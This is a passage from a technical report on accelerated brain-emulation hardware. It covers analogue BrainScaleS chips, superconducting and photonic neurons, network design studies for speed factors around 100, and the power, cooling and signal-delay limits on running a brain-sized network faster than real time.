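The processors also handle only integers of 8 or 16 bits, so they would normally round very small changes in weight down to zero. Atoui and colleagues instead rounded up or down at random, which keeps the average change correct. The result matched a software version in four standard tests, but only for a single synapse. On a full chip, each processor would have to update 256 rows of synapses in each 50-microsecond step, which leaves about 0.2 microseconds per row. Complex learning in every synapse would therefore probably require a lower speed factor.

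### Limits on size and accuracy

A digital processor can simulate more neurons by taking longer over each step. An analogue circuit can't switch between neurons, because its voltage changes continuously. The number of circuits therefore limits the size of the network, and engineers can't pause the neurons to wait for late spikes.

An accelerated analogue chip's speed can be adjusted only within the range its circuits allow. In most circuits on Aamir and colleagues' prototype, the membrane time constant could be set between 0.35 and 16.6 microseconds, so a neuron with a membrane time constant of 10 ms could run at about 600 to 29,000 times real time. But the synaptic time constant could not go below about 1.24 microseconds, so a synapse whose input fades over 2 ms limits the speed to about 1,600 times real time.

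No two analogue circuits are exactly alike. When Aamir and colleagues set all the neurons on their prototypes to a time constant of 10 microseconds, the standard deviation of the measured time constants was 41% of that value. Calibrating each neuron separately reduced it to 4.5%. The remaining errors are largely constant, unlike the random noise in a brain, so an emulated neuron might always respond slightly too fast or too slowly. Nobody knows how many such errors an emulation could contain and still be faithful.

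A wafer also contains faulty parts. Chip makers usually discard defective chips, but BrainScaleS-1 keeps the wafer in one piece. In *From Clean Room to Machine Room*, Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) describe a design that can work despite component failures.

The hardest limit to overcome is the number of inputs per neuron, called the fan-in. A BrainScaleS-2 neuron circuit has 256 synapses, while a neuron in the cortical microcircuit receives about 3,880. Engineers can join 16 circuits to make one neuron with enough inputs, but a chip then holds only 32 neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips.

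BrainScaleS-1 has the same problem. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) reports that each neuron circuit has 224 synapses and that up to 64 circuits can be joined, for a maximum of 14,336 synapses. Even when there are enough synapse circuits, the wiring may not be able to connect the right ones. Some of the model's synapses are then missing from the wafer, either because the hardware can't implement them or because the software that assigns them hasn't found a way to.

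Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues therefore had to change the microcircuit. They reduced both the number of neurons and the inputs per neuron to about a tenth and strengthened the remaining synapses to compensate. A network of that size should have had about 3 million synapses, but theirs had 2.4 million, or about 300 per neuron, so roughly a fifth probably could not be connected. The team also changed the type of synapse and lengthened the synaptic time constants, which were too short for the hardware. The reduced network fired at rates similar to those of a software version with the same changes, but losing a fifth of the synapses would be unacceptable in an emulation of a person's brain.

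A network the size of the human brain, with 100 trillion synapses, would need 2.3 million such wafers if every synapse circuit were usable. The reduced microcircuit used only about 5% of the synapse circuits, and at that rate the brain would need about 42 million wafers.

### Spikes that leave the chip

At speed factor 10,000, a biological delay of 0.1 ms leaves 10 nanoseconds to deliver a spike. A signal can travel about two metres of cable in that time, but the electronics at both ends also need time to process it. Vogginger and colleagues measured a delay of 230 nanoseconds from the circuit boards around a BrainScaleS-1 wafer to a chip on it, which corresponds to 2.3 ms of biological time. The machine can send an input spike early if the experimenter already knows when it should arrive, but it can't do this for a spike from a neuron on another wafer.

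The link to each chip also can carry only one spike every 56 nanoseconds, or 0.56 ms of biological time. Spikes that arrive closer together queue, and the link loses some if the queue gets too long. Vogginger and colleagues tested this with recorded spikes from a simulated network of 500 neurons. With 15 neurons per chip, almost every spike got through, but with 40, the links lost 13% of spikes and badly distorted the activity. These neurons fired about 40 times a second, far more often than an average human neuron, so the same links could serve more neurons in a network that fires less often.

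When spike messages arrive late, a digital simulation normally waits and runs more slowly. An analogue network keeps running at full speed, so late spikes take effect at the wrong time or not at all. Its nominal speed factor can therefore stay at 1,000 or 10,000 even as the emulation becomes inaccurate.

In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) connected four chips through a central unit. A spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another, or about 1 ms of biological time at a speed factor of 1,000. That is fast enough for many connections between brain areas, but about ten times too slow for a delay of 0.1 ms. The planned system has at least 120 chips, with 61,000 neuron circuits and 15 million synapses, and would add about 0.4 microseconds to the delay. Ilmberger and Schemmel suggest lowering the speed factor for networks that can't tolerate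 these delays.

A newer design would connect the chips more directly. In *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) place a small routing chip beside each BrainScaleS-2 chip and connect the routers in a grid. In their simulations, a spike took 16 nanoseconds to pass from one router to the next. At speed factor 1,000, that is only 0.016 ms of biological time. The final router, which has to choose each spike's route, will probably be slower.

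Each link could carry one spike per nanosecond, or a million per biological second at this speed. The full microcircuit produces about 250,000, so bandwidth should be sufficient. The number of hops is a bigger problem. The microcircuit's roughly 2,400 chips would form a grid of about 49 by 49, and the longest route would take 96 hops and at least 1.5 microseconds. If every spike with a delay of 0.1 ms in the model had to arrive on time, the speed factor would be limited to about 65, well below the slowest setting of the prototype's circuits. Most of the model's delays are longer than that, so many spikes would still arrive on time at higher speeds.

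### Analogue and digital machines compared

The four Graphcore processors with the digital speed record are the closest digital counterpart to these analogue systems.

| | BrainScaleS-1 | BrainScaleS-2 | Graphcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed factor | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | 22.7 |
| Network size | 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses in the reduced microcircuit | 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses per chip | 77,169 neurons and 300 million synapses in the full microcircuit |
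| Energy per synaptic event | under 12 nanojoules, whole system | no comparable figure | 13 nanojoules, processors only |
| Precision of weights | 4 bits, or 16 levels | 6 bits, or 64 levels | 16 or 32 bits |
| Flexibility | fixed type of neuron, connections limited by wiring | fixed type of neuron, programmable learning rules | programmable neurons and connections |

The analogue machine's advantage is smaller when measured in synaptic events per second. BrainScaleS-1 handled 162 billion, about seven times as many as the Graphcore processors, even though its speed factor was 440 times higher. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the potential of analogue hardware, because their wafer uses manufacturing technology from 1999 and they expect its lead to grow in models with plasticity.

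The two use roughly the same amount of energy. The figure for BrainScaleS-1 assumes that the system draws its maximum of 2 kilowatts, although the reduced microcircuit uses only a small part of the wafer. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) gives 0.1 nanojoules per event for a wafer with every synapse in use and neurons firing 40 times a second. At one spike per second, the same power would be about 4 nanojoules per event. By that estimate, 2.3 million fully used wafers could run a brain-sized network at 10,000 times real time on up to about 4.7 gigawatts, not counting the links between wafers.

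The main arguments for digital hardware are accuracy and flexibility. The Graphcore processors store every synapse of the full circuit separately, and Schöfmann and colleagues can change the neuron model by recompiling the program, which takes seconds. Senk and colleagues also question whether each neuron needs its own circuit. Transistors and wires are so much faster than biological neurons that many emulated neurons can share them, which saves hardware. But sharing reduces speed, so it is less attractive for an emulation that has to run thousands of times faster than real time.

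Smaller transistors would help both analogue and digital machines, but probably digital ones more. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues expect smaller transistors to make room for more versatile analogue circuits. Heinemann and Schemmel say that the analogue part of a BrainScaleS-2 chip gains less from newer manufacturing technology than its digital processors do. A larger analogue network would therefore need many more chips, and its spikes would have to cross more of the slow links between them.

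## Superconducting and photonic neurons, demonstrated and proposed

BrainScaleS builds its neurons from ordinary transistors. Neurons made from superconductors or lasers can fire far more often, because their spikes last picoseconds or nanoseconds, while a brain's last about a millisecond. Measurements on single devices correspond to speed factors from about 20,000 to 90 million. But most demonstrations contain fewer than twenty neurons, so every figure for a whole brain is a projection.

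### Josephson junctions

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, separated by a thin insulating barrier. Up to a critical current, electrons cross the barrier without any voltage. Crotty, Schult and Segall (2010), in *Josephson junction simulation of neurons*, describe the junction with the equation

i = φ″ + Γφ′ + sin φ

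In this equation, i is the current as a fraction of the critical current, Γ is the damping, and φ is the difference in phase between the electrons' quantum waves on the two sides. The primes are rates of change. A pendulum with friction obeys the same equation, with φ as its angle and i as the force twisting it. A weak force holds the pendulum at a tilt, while a stronger push can swing it over the top once before it settles again. In the junction, each full turn of φ produces a voltage pulse a few picoseconds long.

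Crotty and colleagues' neuron has two junctions in a loop, and a steady current keeps both just below the critical point. Extra input pushes the first junction past that point, which adds magnetic flux to the loop, much as sodium ions raise a neuron's voltage. The flux then pushes the second junction past its critical point, which removes the flux, much as potassium ions restore the resting voltage. The circuit can hardly fire again until this reset finishes, so it has a refractory period without a separate rule for one.

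In their simulations, a spike took about 50 picoseconds. That would allow 20 billion spikes a second, 20 million times the 1,000 a second they give for mammalian neurons. They estimated that one chip could hold 10,000 neurons, because engineers had already made chips with 20,000 junctions. At two junctions per neuron, that estimate leaves none for axons.

Segall, LeGro and colleagues built a chip with two Josephson junction neurons, each exciting the other through an axon of 20 junctions (*Synchronization dynamics on the picosecond timescale in coupled Josephson junction neurons*, 2016). The neurons fired 25 to 50 billion times a second. Their spikes were too fast to record directly, so the researchers calculated the firing rate from the average voltage. They also sent copies of both neurons' spikes to one gate, which fired at the same rate as each neuron when the two fired together and at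 twice that rate when they alternated. Changing the strength or delay of the synapses switched the pair between the two patterns.

Segall and colleagues describe the chip as more than 70,000 times faster than conventional digital methods. That figure comes from comparing 51 minutes of measurements on the chip with a digital simulation that took about 60 hours and covered a thousandth as many settings, so it isn't a speed factor.

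### A programmable superconducting core

*Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent chip that stores incoming pulses as current in a superconducting loop, where a resistor lets the current leak away over tens of picoseconds. External currents adjust each neuron's threshold and each synapse's weight. All pulses are the same size, so a synapse with weight 4 sends four of them.

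The circuits ran at up to 45 GHz, or one pulse every 22 picoseconds. If that interval represented a refractory period of 2 ms, the speed factor would be 90 million. But a synapse with the maximum weight of 20 must send 20 pulses in a row, which takes about 460 picoseconds at the simulated spacing. Fitting those pulses into 2 ms of biological time would lower the speed factor to about 4 million.

The largest core that Wang and colleagues built has four neurons and 16 synapses. It correctly classified four-pixel images and measurements of iris flowers. It has 1,050 junctions, or about 66 per synapse. The largest superconducting circuits so far have about a million junctions, enough at this ratio for some 15,600 synapses, which is how many four neurons of the cortical microcircuit have. An emulation with 100 trillion synapses would need more than six billion such chips.

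Golden, Semenov and Tolpygo built a three-by-three array of superconducting neurons, described in *Development of a Neuromorphic Network Using BioSFQ Circuits* (2024). They accept that even projected densities are too low to compete directly with conventional chips, and argue that superconducting electronics needs new algorithms and architectures to make use of its low energy consumption. *Pattern recognition with superconducting wirelet neurons* (2026) proposes a simpler device, a single superconducting filament that fires when its current exceeds a critical value. *A new family of bioSFQ logic/memory cells* (2021), a design from the same line of research as the array, cites clock rates of about 770 GHz for superconducting electronics, but no network of neurons has approached this component speed.

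### The cost of cooling

These circuits work at about 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium. Thermodynamics sets the minimum power a refrigerator needs for each watt of heat it removes:

watts of power per watt removed ≥ (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

Removing one watt of heat from a chip at 4 K takes at least 74 watts when the room is at 300 K. Primavera and Shainline (2021) report in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* that the best real systems need somewhat less than 400 watts. They assume 1,000 watts because that is typical of smaller laboratory coolers.

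Wang and colleagues project that a core with 1,024 synapses would be at least 144 times as energy-efficient as conventional neuromorphic chips, excluding cooling. With cooling included, at 300 watts for each watt of heat removed, the core would perform 311 billion synaptic operations per joule, fewer than the 474 billion they list for Tianjic, a conventional chip.

The comparison would be worse for a brain emulation, whose synapses are idle most of the time. The projected core draws about 25 milliwatts, nearly all of it even when no spikes arrive. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would give off 2.4 gigawatts of heat at 4 K, and cooling them would take more than 700 gigawatts. Wang and colleagues suggest using a newer type of circuit that draws almost no power when idle. Based on their projection for that circuit, the same emulation could run at a million times real time on about 11 megawatts,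 including cooling but not long-distance wiring.

### Superconducting neurons that communicate by light

Wiring is a separate problem, because a Josephson circuit can drive only about ten others directly. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) proposes sending spikes as light, since one pulse can split among as many receivers as it has photons. Jeffrey Shainline developed this design with colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute.

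When a neuron fires, a tiny light source sends a pulse through channels called waveguides to all the neuron's synapses. Each synapse has a superconducting nanowire that briefly becomes resistive when it absorbs a photon. This diverts current into a Josephson junction, which emits a train of pulses into a storage loop. The current through the junction sets the number of pulses, and therefore the synapse's weight. A resistor lets the stored current fade.

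Khan, Primavera and colleagues built superconducting synapses that detect single photons, and measured them responding to more than 10 million spikes a second (*Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, 2022). That is a speed factor of about 20,000 if the shortest gap between a biological neuron's spikes is 2 ms. The synapses' stored input faded over 271 nanoseconds to 5.8 milliseconds, depending on the design, so the same technology could also run in real time.

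Khan and colleagues tested one synapse at a time, not a complete neuron, and a laser outside the chip provided the input. They cooled the synapses to between 0.8 and 0.9 K. At 0.8 K, removing each watt of heat takes at least 374 watts of power, five times as much as at 4 K. Each synapse covered at least 0.32 square millimetres, but the group says it didn't try to save space and expects a mature version to fit into a square 30 micrometres wide, about 350 times smaller in area.

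The projections for whole networks are much more ambitious. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (Shainline, Chiles and colleagues, 2018) calculates that a 300 mm wafer could hold a million neurons and 200 million synapses. The neurons would fire up to 20 million times a second, and the wafer would give off about 1 watt. The paper puts the speed at up to 30,000 times that of any living creature and estimates that a system with as many neurons as the human cortex would take up about a cubic metre. But this design has only 200 synapses per neuron, and 100 trillion synapses would need 500,000 wafers.

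Primavera and Shainline later estimated that 10,000 wafers could hold a network on the scale of the human cortex, with about 1,000 synapses per neuron. Each wafer would need at least five layers of waveguides and eight of superconducting electronics, but laboratories had stacked only two layers of junctions. They calculated that a brain-sized network could run 10,000 times faster than real time on 10 megawatts.

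That power estimate depends mostly on the efficiency of the light sources. Each synaptic event takes at least a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) of light, including cooling. Running a brain 10,000 times faster than real time raises its 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second to 10¹⁸. Perfectly efficient light sources and waveguides would then use a kilowatt, while an efficiency of one in 10,000 would use the full 10 megawatts. The silicon light sources that Primavera and Shainline describe as best suited to integration had reached an efficiency of only one in a million, which would require a gigawatt.

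Superconducting circuits also produce signals of about a millivolt, but a light source needs about a volt. In an experiment that Primavera and Shainline cite, a superconducting switch drove a light source on a separate chip 10,000 times a second. A neuron can fire a few hundred times a second, so a link at that rate would limit an emulation to a few dozen times real time.

The group has responded to some of the other objections. Shainline argues that cooling would save power overall in a large system, because it multiplies the power needed by about a thousand but could let the light sources and detectors use 100,000 times less. Another objection is that a superconducting neuron may accept only about 100 inputs if each has to be able to make it fire alone. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons II* (Shainline, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) presents a design in which one loop combines input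 from 1,000 synapses. *An active dendritic tree can mitigate fan-in limitations in superconducting neurons* (2021) proposes dividing the inputs among branches, as biological neurons do.

Superconducting loops could also store the weights, as circulating currents. Primavera and Shainline calculate that a loop 5 micrometres wide could hold more than a thousand distinct levels and switch between them without wearing out. But the current disappears if the loop warms up, so an emulation would lose its memories in a cooling failure unless it had a copy elsewhere.

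Shainline now runs Great Sky, a company developing the technology commercially. The company told Semafor in March 2026 that its device can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on graphics processors. This compares the device with other AI hardware, not with a brain. On 1 December 2026, Great Sky announced a partnership with the Belgian research centre imec to develop superconducting AI chips (Photonics Online, *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*).

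### Lasers and other photonic neurons

Photonic neurons work at room temperature, and their spikes are pulses of light. The most common type is a laser with one section that amplifies light and another that absorbs it. Input builds up energy in the amplifying section until the light overwhelms the absorber and the laser emits a short pulse. The pulse uses up the stored energy, so the laser can't fire again until it has recharged.

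*Hardware-aware Lightweight Photonic Spiking Neural Network for Pattern Classification* (2025) describes an array of 16 such lasers on a chip 4 mm long and 0.3 mm wide. The lasers could pulse up to about 5 billion times a second, a speed factor of about 10 million. In *Hardware implementation of photonic neuromorphic autonomous navigation* (2026), a similar array handled only the final layer of a network that steers a vehicle or robot, and the set-up also included a digital computer and an FPGA.

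Other devices spike more slowly or in a different way. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) reviews neurons made from silicon microrings, tiny loops of waveguide that trap light of particular wavelengths. Light in a ring changes which wavelengths the ring traps, and this can make the ring release a pulse, after which it has to recover. *Resonate-and-Fire Photonic-Electronic Spiking Neurons for Fast and Efficient Light-Enabled Neuromorphic Processing Systems* (2025) demonstrates a semiconductor diode that produces nanosecond electrical spikes. The diode fires when two weak light pulses arrive at the right interval, which depends on the diode's natural oscillation period of tens of nanoseconds.

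In *Reconfigurable photonic neural networks using parallel laser graded neurons*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use lasers with graded responses to reduce the delay from refractory (recovery) periods. Each operation uses a few picojoules. This approach helps with their tasks, edge detection and pattern recognition, but an emulation has to reproduce the refractory periods of the original neurons.

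Light is also hard to store. Shainline notes that compact optical cavities rarely hold it for more than a nanosecond. A neuron whose voltage fades over 20 ms would have to run at least 20 million times faster than real time for the voltage to fade within that nanosecond. Slower operation, or learning that lasts for years, needs another kind of memory. Phase-change materials can keep a weight without power, but Primavera and Shainline list heat and wear as concerns. They estimate that a synapse running 10,000 times faster than real time would need to survive 100 billion changes over a few decades.

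Photonic components are large because they can't shrink much below the wavelength of light, about 1.5 micrometres in most of these designs. Each laser in the 16-laser array takes up 0.075 square millimetres, so 86 billion of them would cover about 6,500 square metres, not counting synapses. *SEPhIA* (2025) proposes an architecture with fewer than one laser per neuron, which would reduce this area.

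Primavera and Shainline also consider transistor neurons that operate at room temperature and communicate by light. Such neurons have fired more than 100 million times a second, equivalent to a speed factor of about 200,000. Ordinary light detectors are fast enough to detect signals at this rate, but they need about a thousand times as much light as superconducting ones.

### How far a signal travels during one spike

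The table converts the measured speeds into distances, assuming that signals travel at 200,000 km/s and that the shortest interval between spikes represents 2 ms in a brain.

| Device | Shortest measured interval | Equivalent speed factor | Distance a signal travels in that time | Largest demonstration described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson neuron | 22 picoseconds | 90 million | 4.4 mm | 4 neurons, 16 synapses |
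| Spiking laser | 200 picoseconds | 10 million | 4 cm | 16 lasers |
| Single-photon synapse | 100 nanoseconds | 20,000 | 20 m | individual synapses |

These distances are close to the maximum that signal delay allows for a machine laid out like a brain. The synapses on Wang and colleagues' chip are about 0.3 mm apart, so only about 200 would fit in a square 4.4 mm wide. A single neuron in the cortical microcircuit needs almost twenty times as many. Larger Josephson networks would therefore have to run more slowly or pack their synapses much more densely.

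The 86 billion lasers would have the same problem. A square array of them would be about 80 metres wide, and a signal would take 400 nanoseconds to cross it. At 10 million times real time, that delay equals 4 seconds of biological time, far longer than any delay between brain regions.

Shainline argues that the speed of light more than makes up for larger components. By his estimate, an optoelectronic synapse is about 1,000 times as wide as a biological one, but light travels 150 million times faster than signals in the cortex. He calculates that a network covering 100,000 square metres, the size of a large data centre, could synchronise its activity a million times a second. Synchronising requires only that a signal cross the network within one cycle, but an emulation also has to match the delay of each connection. If it had to reproduce axons that conduct at 60 m/s, a machine about 300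 metres across would be limited to roughly 1,600 times real time.

An optoelectronic emulation of one brain could be much smaller. If 10,000 wafers fit into a cubic metre, as the 2018 design implies, 500,000 would fill a cube less than 4 metres wide. With the same axons, signal delay would limit that machine to about 135,000 times real time. The detectors that Khan and colleagues tested would limit it further, to about 20,000 times real time.

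## Design studies of a fast machine for a whole brain

Nobody has built a machine that runs a brain-sized network faster than real time, so estimates of what such a machine would need come from design studies. Engineers choose a target speed, work out how much data has to move in each time step, and check whether known components could move it. The main studies use a target speed factor of 100, which leaves 1 microsecond for each 0.1 ms step. They mostly cover communication and memory, with little on electricity and heat, which become the harder problem as the speed rises.

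### A billion neurons at speed factor 100

*Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2020) presents a network designed for a billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing 10 times a second. That is about 1% of the neurons in a human brain, but they produce 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second of biological time, as many as a human brain whose neurons average one spike per second.

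In this design, a million nodes each simulate 1,000 neurons in a square of cortex about 0.11 mm wide, and neighbouring nodes simulate neighbouring squares. The fastest axons in the model conduct at 60 m/s, so a spike travels up to 6 mm, or 53 squares, in one time step. In an ordinary mesh, each node has links only to its nearest neighbours, so messages would have to make 50 to 75 hops per step. Each hop would have to take less than 20 nanoseconds, but Kauth and colleagues estimate that a hop between chips takes at least 100 nanoseconds with current technology.

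The design solves this by adding long links. Each node has 32 links, which lead in eight directions to the nodes 1, 3, 11 and 31 places away. Two hops per step are then enough for even the fastest axons.

The amount of data is a separate problem. If every spike went to every node, each node would have to handle 128 terabits (trillion bits) per second. Sending a separate message to each target neuron would take even more. Kauth and colleagues instead send each spike over long links to evenly spaced nodes across the machine, which pass it on to the nearby nodes that need it. Because 40% of a neuron's targets lie within half a millimetre, the spike also goes to all nodes immediately around its source. This scheme needs 2.3 terabits per second per node and no stored routing tables.

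The team then simulated the network's timing. Two hops of 100 nanoseconds would allow a speed factor of almost 500 if nothing else took time. Reserving 500 nanoseconds per step for updating neurons lowers it to about 140. With links that carry exactly 2.3 terabits per second per node, messages queue and the speed factor drops to 81. Reaching 100 requires about 3 terabits per second per node, or about 4.5 if each hop takes 200 nanoseconds.

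Kauth and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf chips already meet these requirements, since the links of a large FPGA can carry more than 8 terabits per second in total. Their own measurements give some reason to doubt this, because a message on their test board took 140 nanoseconds over a link running at 6 gigabits per second and 270 nanoseconds at 12.5 gigabits per second. The design needs more than 90 gigabits per second on every link, and faster links tend to use more elaborate encoding, which adds delay.

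The group later used the same type of board to build neuroAIx, the 35-board cluster that ran the cortical microcircuit at a speed factor of 20. On this cluster, Kauth and colleagues measured that a message took 794 nanoseconds to travel from one board to the next. Two hops at that speed take 1.6 microseconds, longer than the whole time step at speed factor 100. They also found that their timing simulator was very inaccurate when they set it up from data sheets, and became reliable only after they calibrated it with measurements from the cluster. The 2020 projection came from an earlier stage of this work, before the cluster existed, so it could not be checked against such measurements.

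A version with thousands of boards would need the long links, because it could no longer send every spike to every board. Newer FPGAs would help because they have links up to eight times as fast and twice as many memory channels. In a keynote talk at the NEST Conference, *Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks* (2024), Tobias Gemmeke, who supervised the project, compared the cluster's measured speed with a blueprint for a machine with a projected speed factor of 100.

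### Networks shaped by the brain's wiring

The billion-neuron study assumes that every patch of cortex has the same pattern of connections. Kleijnen (2024), in *NeuCoNS and Stacked-Net*, used the more varied wiring of the 4.1-million-neuron model of macaque visual cortex. His program NeuCoNS counts the messages that pass through each node, and its counts agreed well with traffic measured on an existing machine.

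At speed factor 100, an ordinary mesh would have to carry about 72 gigabits per second through each node. The longest routes have 34 to 122 hops, depending on the mesh. Kleijnen allows half of each step for communication, so even a 34-hop route allows only 14.7 nanoseconds per hop. This limit is stricter than necessary, because spikes between distant areas are usually not due until several steps later.

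Kleijnen's alternative, Stacked-Net, relies on a regularity in the wiring. Suppose a neuron has a 0.5% chance of connecting to any given neuron in another area. If a node holds 1,000 neurons from that area, the chance that at least one of them needs the spike is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 99%

Almost every node in the area needs the spike, so the network may as well send it to all of them. Stacked-Net groups nodes into clusters, and a spike that reaches a cluster goes to every node in it. Between clusters, spikes travel on a stack of separate meshes, one for each node in a cluster.

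With 8 to 16 nodes per cluster, the busiest router in Stacked-Net handles 83 to 91% less traffic than in a comparable mesh, and the longest route shrinks from 46 hops to between 13 and 18. The extra hardware is modest, at about seven ports per node, while a mesh with added long links needs 20 to match the 13 hops. But completing 13 hops in 500 nanoseconds allows only 38 nanoseconds per hop, well below the 100 nanoseconds that Kauth and colleagues consider feasible between chips. Engineers would have to put many nodes on each chip or let distant spikes take several steps to arrive.

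Stacked-Net also doesn't reduce the number of spikes a node has to receive. Some nodes in the macaque model get input from 2.5 million neurons. If these fire 10 times per simulated second, a node at speed factor 100 receives 2.5 billion spikes per real second, or one every 0.4 nanoseconds, and has to check whether each one goes to any of its neurons. Kleijnen's program uses average traffic, so bursts would make the real requirement higher.

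### Memory inside each node

Once a spike arrives, the node still has to look up the spike's synapses. Trensch (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of Architecture Concepts*, calculated this workload for the same macaque model, with 4,096 neurons per node and thus about 1,000 nodes. An average node has to process 7,768 synaptic events in each time step. Trensch assumes that neuron updates, communication and synchronisation together take 500 nanoseconds, which leaves 500 nanoseconds for the synapses, or 100 clock ticks at 200 MHz.

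The node would therefore need 56 parallel processing units and would need to read about 120 gigabytes per second from memory. Trensch notes that recent FPGAs with fast memory in the same package can exceed this rate. Each node of the billion-neuron machine would have about 10,000 events per step, so by the same calculation it would need to read about 160 gigabytes per second.

Looking up a spike's synapses in memory also takes time, about 800 nanoseconds on neuroAIx, including delays in the surrounding circuits. At speed factor 100, that is most of a step. Trensch suggests keeping the most urgent synapses, those with a delay of only one step, in fast memory on the chip. In the cortical microcircuit these are 1.33% of the total, so a node with 4,000 neurons and 10,000 synapses per neuron would need only 4.3 megabytes for them. The node could fetch the rest while it worked on the urgent ones.

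Trensch has built one prototype node, without plasticity, and the faster version exists only as a calculation. The studies suggest that a speed factor of 100 would be difficult to engineer but would need no new kind of component. They give little support for much higher speeds. At a speed factor of 1,000, a step lasts 100 nanoseconds, and a single hop would take all of that time.

### Power at each speed

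The table extends the earlier power estimate for a human brain, based on the Graphcore processors' 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, to other machines and speeds. Power rises in proportion to the speed factor:

| Energy per synaptic event | Real time | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 nJ (neuroAIx, whole boards) | 4.8 MW | 480 MW | 48 GW | 4.8 TW |
| 13 nJ (Graphcore, processors only) | 1.3 MW | 130 MW | 13 GW | 1.3 TW |
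| 9 nJ (estimate for an FPGA's logic alone) | 0.9 MW | 90 MW | 9 GW | 0.9 TW |
| 0.1 nJ (estimate for a fully used BrainScaleS-1 wafer) | 10 kW | 1 MW | 100 MW | 10 GW |
| 0.0002 nJ (a 20-watt brain) | 20 W | 2 kW | 200 kW | 20 MW |

The 9-nanojoule estimate, which Schöfmann and colleagues cite, leaves out memory and other parts of the board. Landauer's limit is far below every row.

At 13 nanojoules per event, an emulation running at 100 times real time uses as much power as a large data centre, and one running at 10,000 times real time uses as much as about a dozen nuclear reactors produce. An hour of subjective experience takes 1.3 megawatt-hours at any speed, which costs about $130 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a faster emulation needs a bigger power supply and cooling system.

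In practice, the energy per event also changes with speed. The neuroAIx boards draw almost as much power when idle as when simulating, so finishing sooner on the same boards saves energy. Longer connections and higher clock rates would raise the energy per event. The table ignores these effects. It also leaves out plasticity and more detailed neurons, which would add to the total.

### Getting the heat out

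Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and components fail if they get too hot, which limits how closely engineers can pack them. An ordinary air-cooled rack uses roughly 5 to 15 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 AI processors, uses about 120 kilowatts in about 1.5 cubic metres, or about 80 kilowatts per cubic metre. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans for racks of 600 kilowatts.

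At speed factor 100 and 13 nanojoules per event, an emulation would fill about 1,100 racks of 120 kilowatts. With three square metres of floor for each rack and its share of the aisles, the racks would occupy a hall 57 metres on each side. A signal would take 0.29 microseconds to cross the hall, more than a quarter of a time step. At speed factor 10,000, the hall would be 570 metres on each side, and a signal would take 2.9 microseconds to cross it, while a time step would last only 10 nanoseconds.

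Better cooling would let the machine shrink. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. Most liquid-cooled computers pump it through metal plates pressed against the chips. Engineers can also cut channels into the chip itself, which brings the water closer to the transistors. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease removed 790 watts from each square centimetre of silicon with channels about 50 micrometres wide. Stacks of chips need such channels between the layers, because heat from the middle would otherwise have to pass through all the chips above or below.

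Cooling a single chip this well is easier than cooling a solid block of them, because the water has to enter and leave through the block's surface. Doubling a cube's width gives it eight times the volume, and so eight times the heat, but only four times the surface. If pipes take up a tenth of one face, and water flows through them at 2 metres per second and warms by 30 °C, it carries away about 25 megawatts per square metre of that face. A cube one metre wide could then give off 25 megawatts per cubic metre, but a cube ten metres wide could average only 2.5, however good the channels inside its chips.

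### Combining heat and delay

A faster emulation needs a larger machine to get rid of its heat, but signals have less time to cross that machine. The following rough estimate, which is original to this report, combines the two limits.

Let P be the power the emulation needs in real time, s its speed factor and q the heat that the cooling system can remove per cubic metre. The machine gives off Ps watts, so its volume has to be at least Ps/q. If it is a cube, each side has a length of at least

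L = (Ps/q)^(1/3)

Signal delay alone limits the speed factor to c′d/L, where c′ is the signal speed and d the minimum delay. Substituting L gives

s ≤ (c′d)^(3/4) × (q/P)^(1/4)

For a delay of 0.1 ms and signals at 200,000 km/s, c′d is 20 km. With P at 1.3 megawatts and q at 100 kilowatts per cubic metre, slightly more than in the GB200 rack, the maximum speed factor is about 900. The machine would be a solid cube 23 metres wide and would use 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. For a delay of 1 ms, the maximum speed factor is about 5,000.

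The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The machine is a solid cube, and a signal has to travel only the length of one side. The diagonal is 1.7 times as long.
- Switches and software take no time.
- Every part of the machine has to hear from every other part within the minimum delay.
- The energy per synaptic event doesn't change with the machine's speed or size.
- Power supplies, pumps and radiators can stand outside the cube.

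The next table varies the energy and the cooling. The last two columns describe the machine at its maximum speed for a delay of 0.1 ms.

| Energy per event | Heat removed per cubic metre | Maximum, d = 0.1 ms | Maximum, d = 1 ms | Width | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 nJ | 10 kW (air-cooled rack) | 360 | 2,000 | 56 m | 1.7 GW |
| 13 nJ | 100 kW | 900 | 5,000 | 23 m | 1.2 GW |
| 13 nJ | 1 MW | 1,600 | 8,900 | 13 m | 2.0 GW |
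| 0.1 nJ | 100 kW | 3,000 | 17,000 | 6.7 m | 30 MW |
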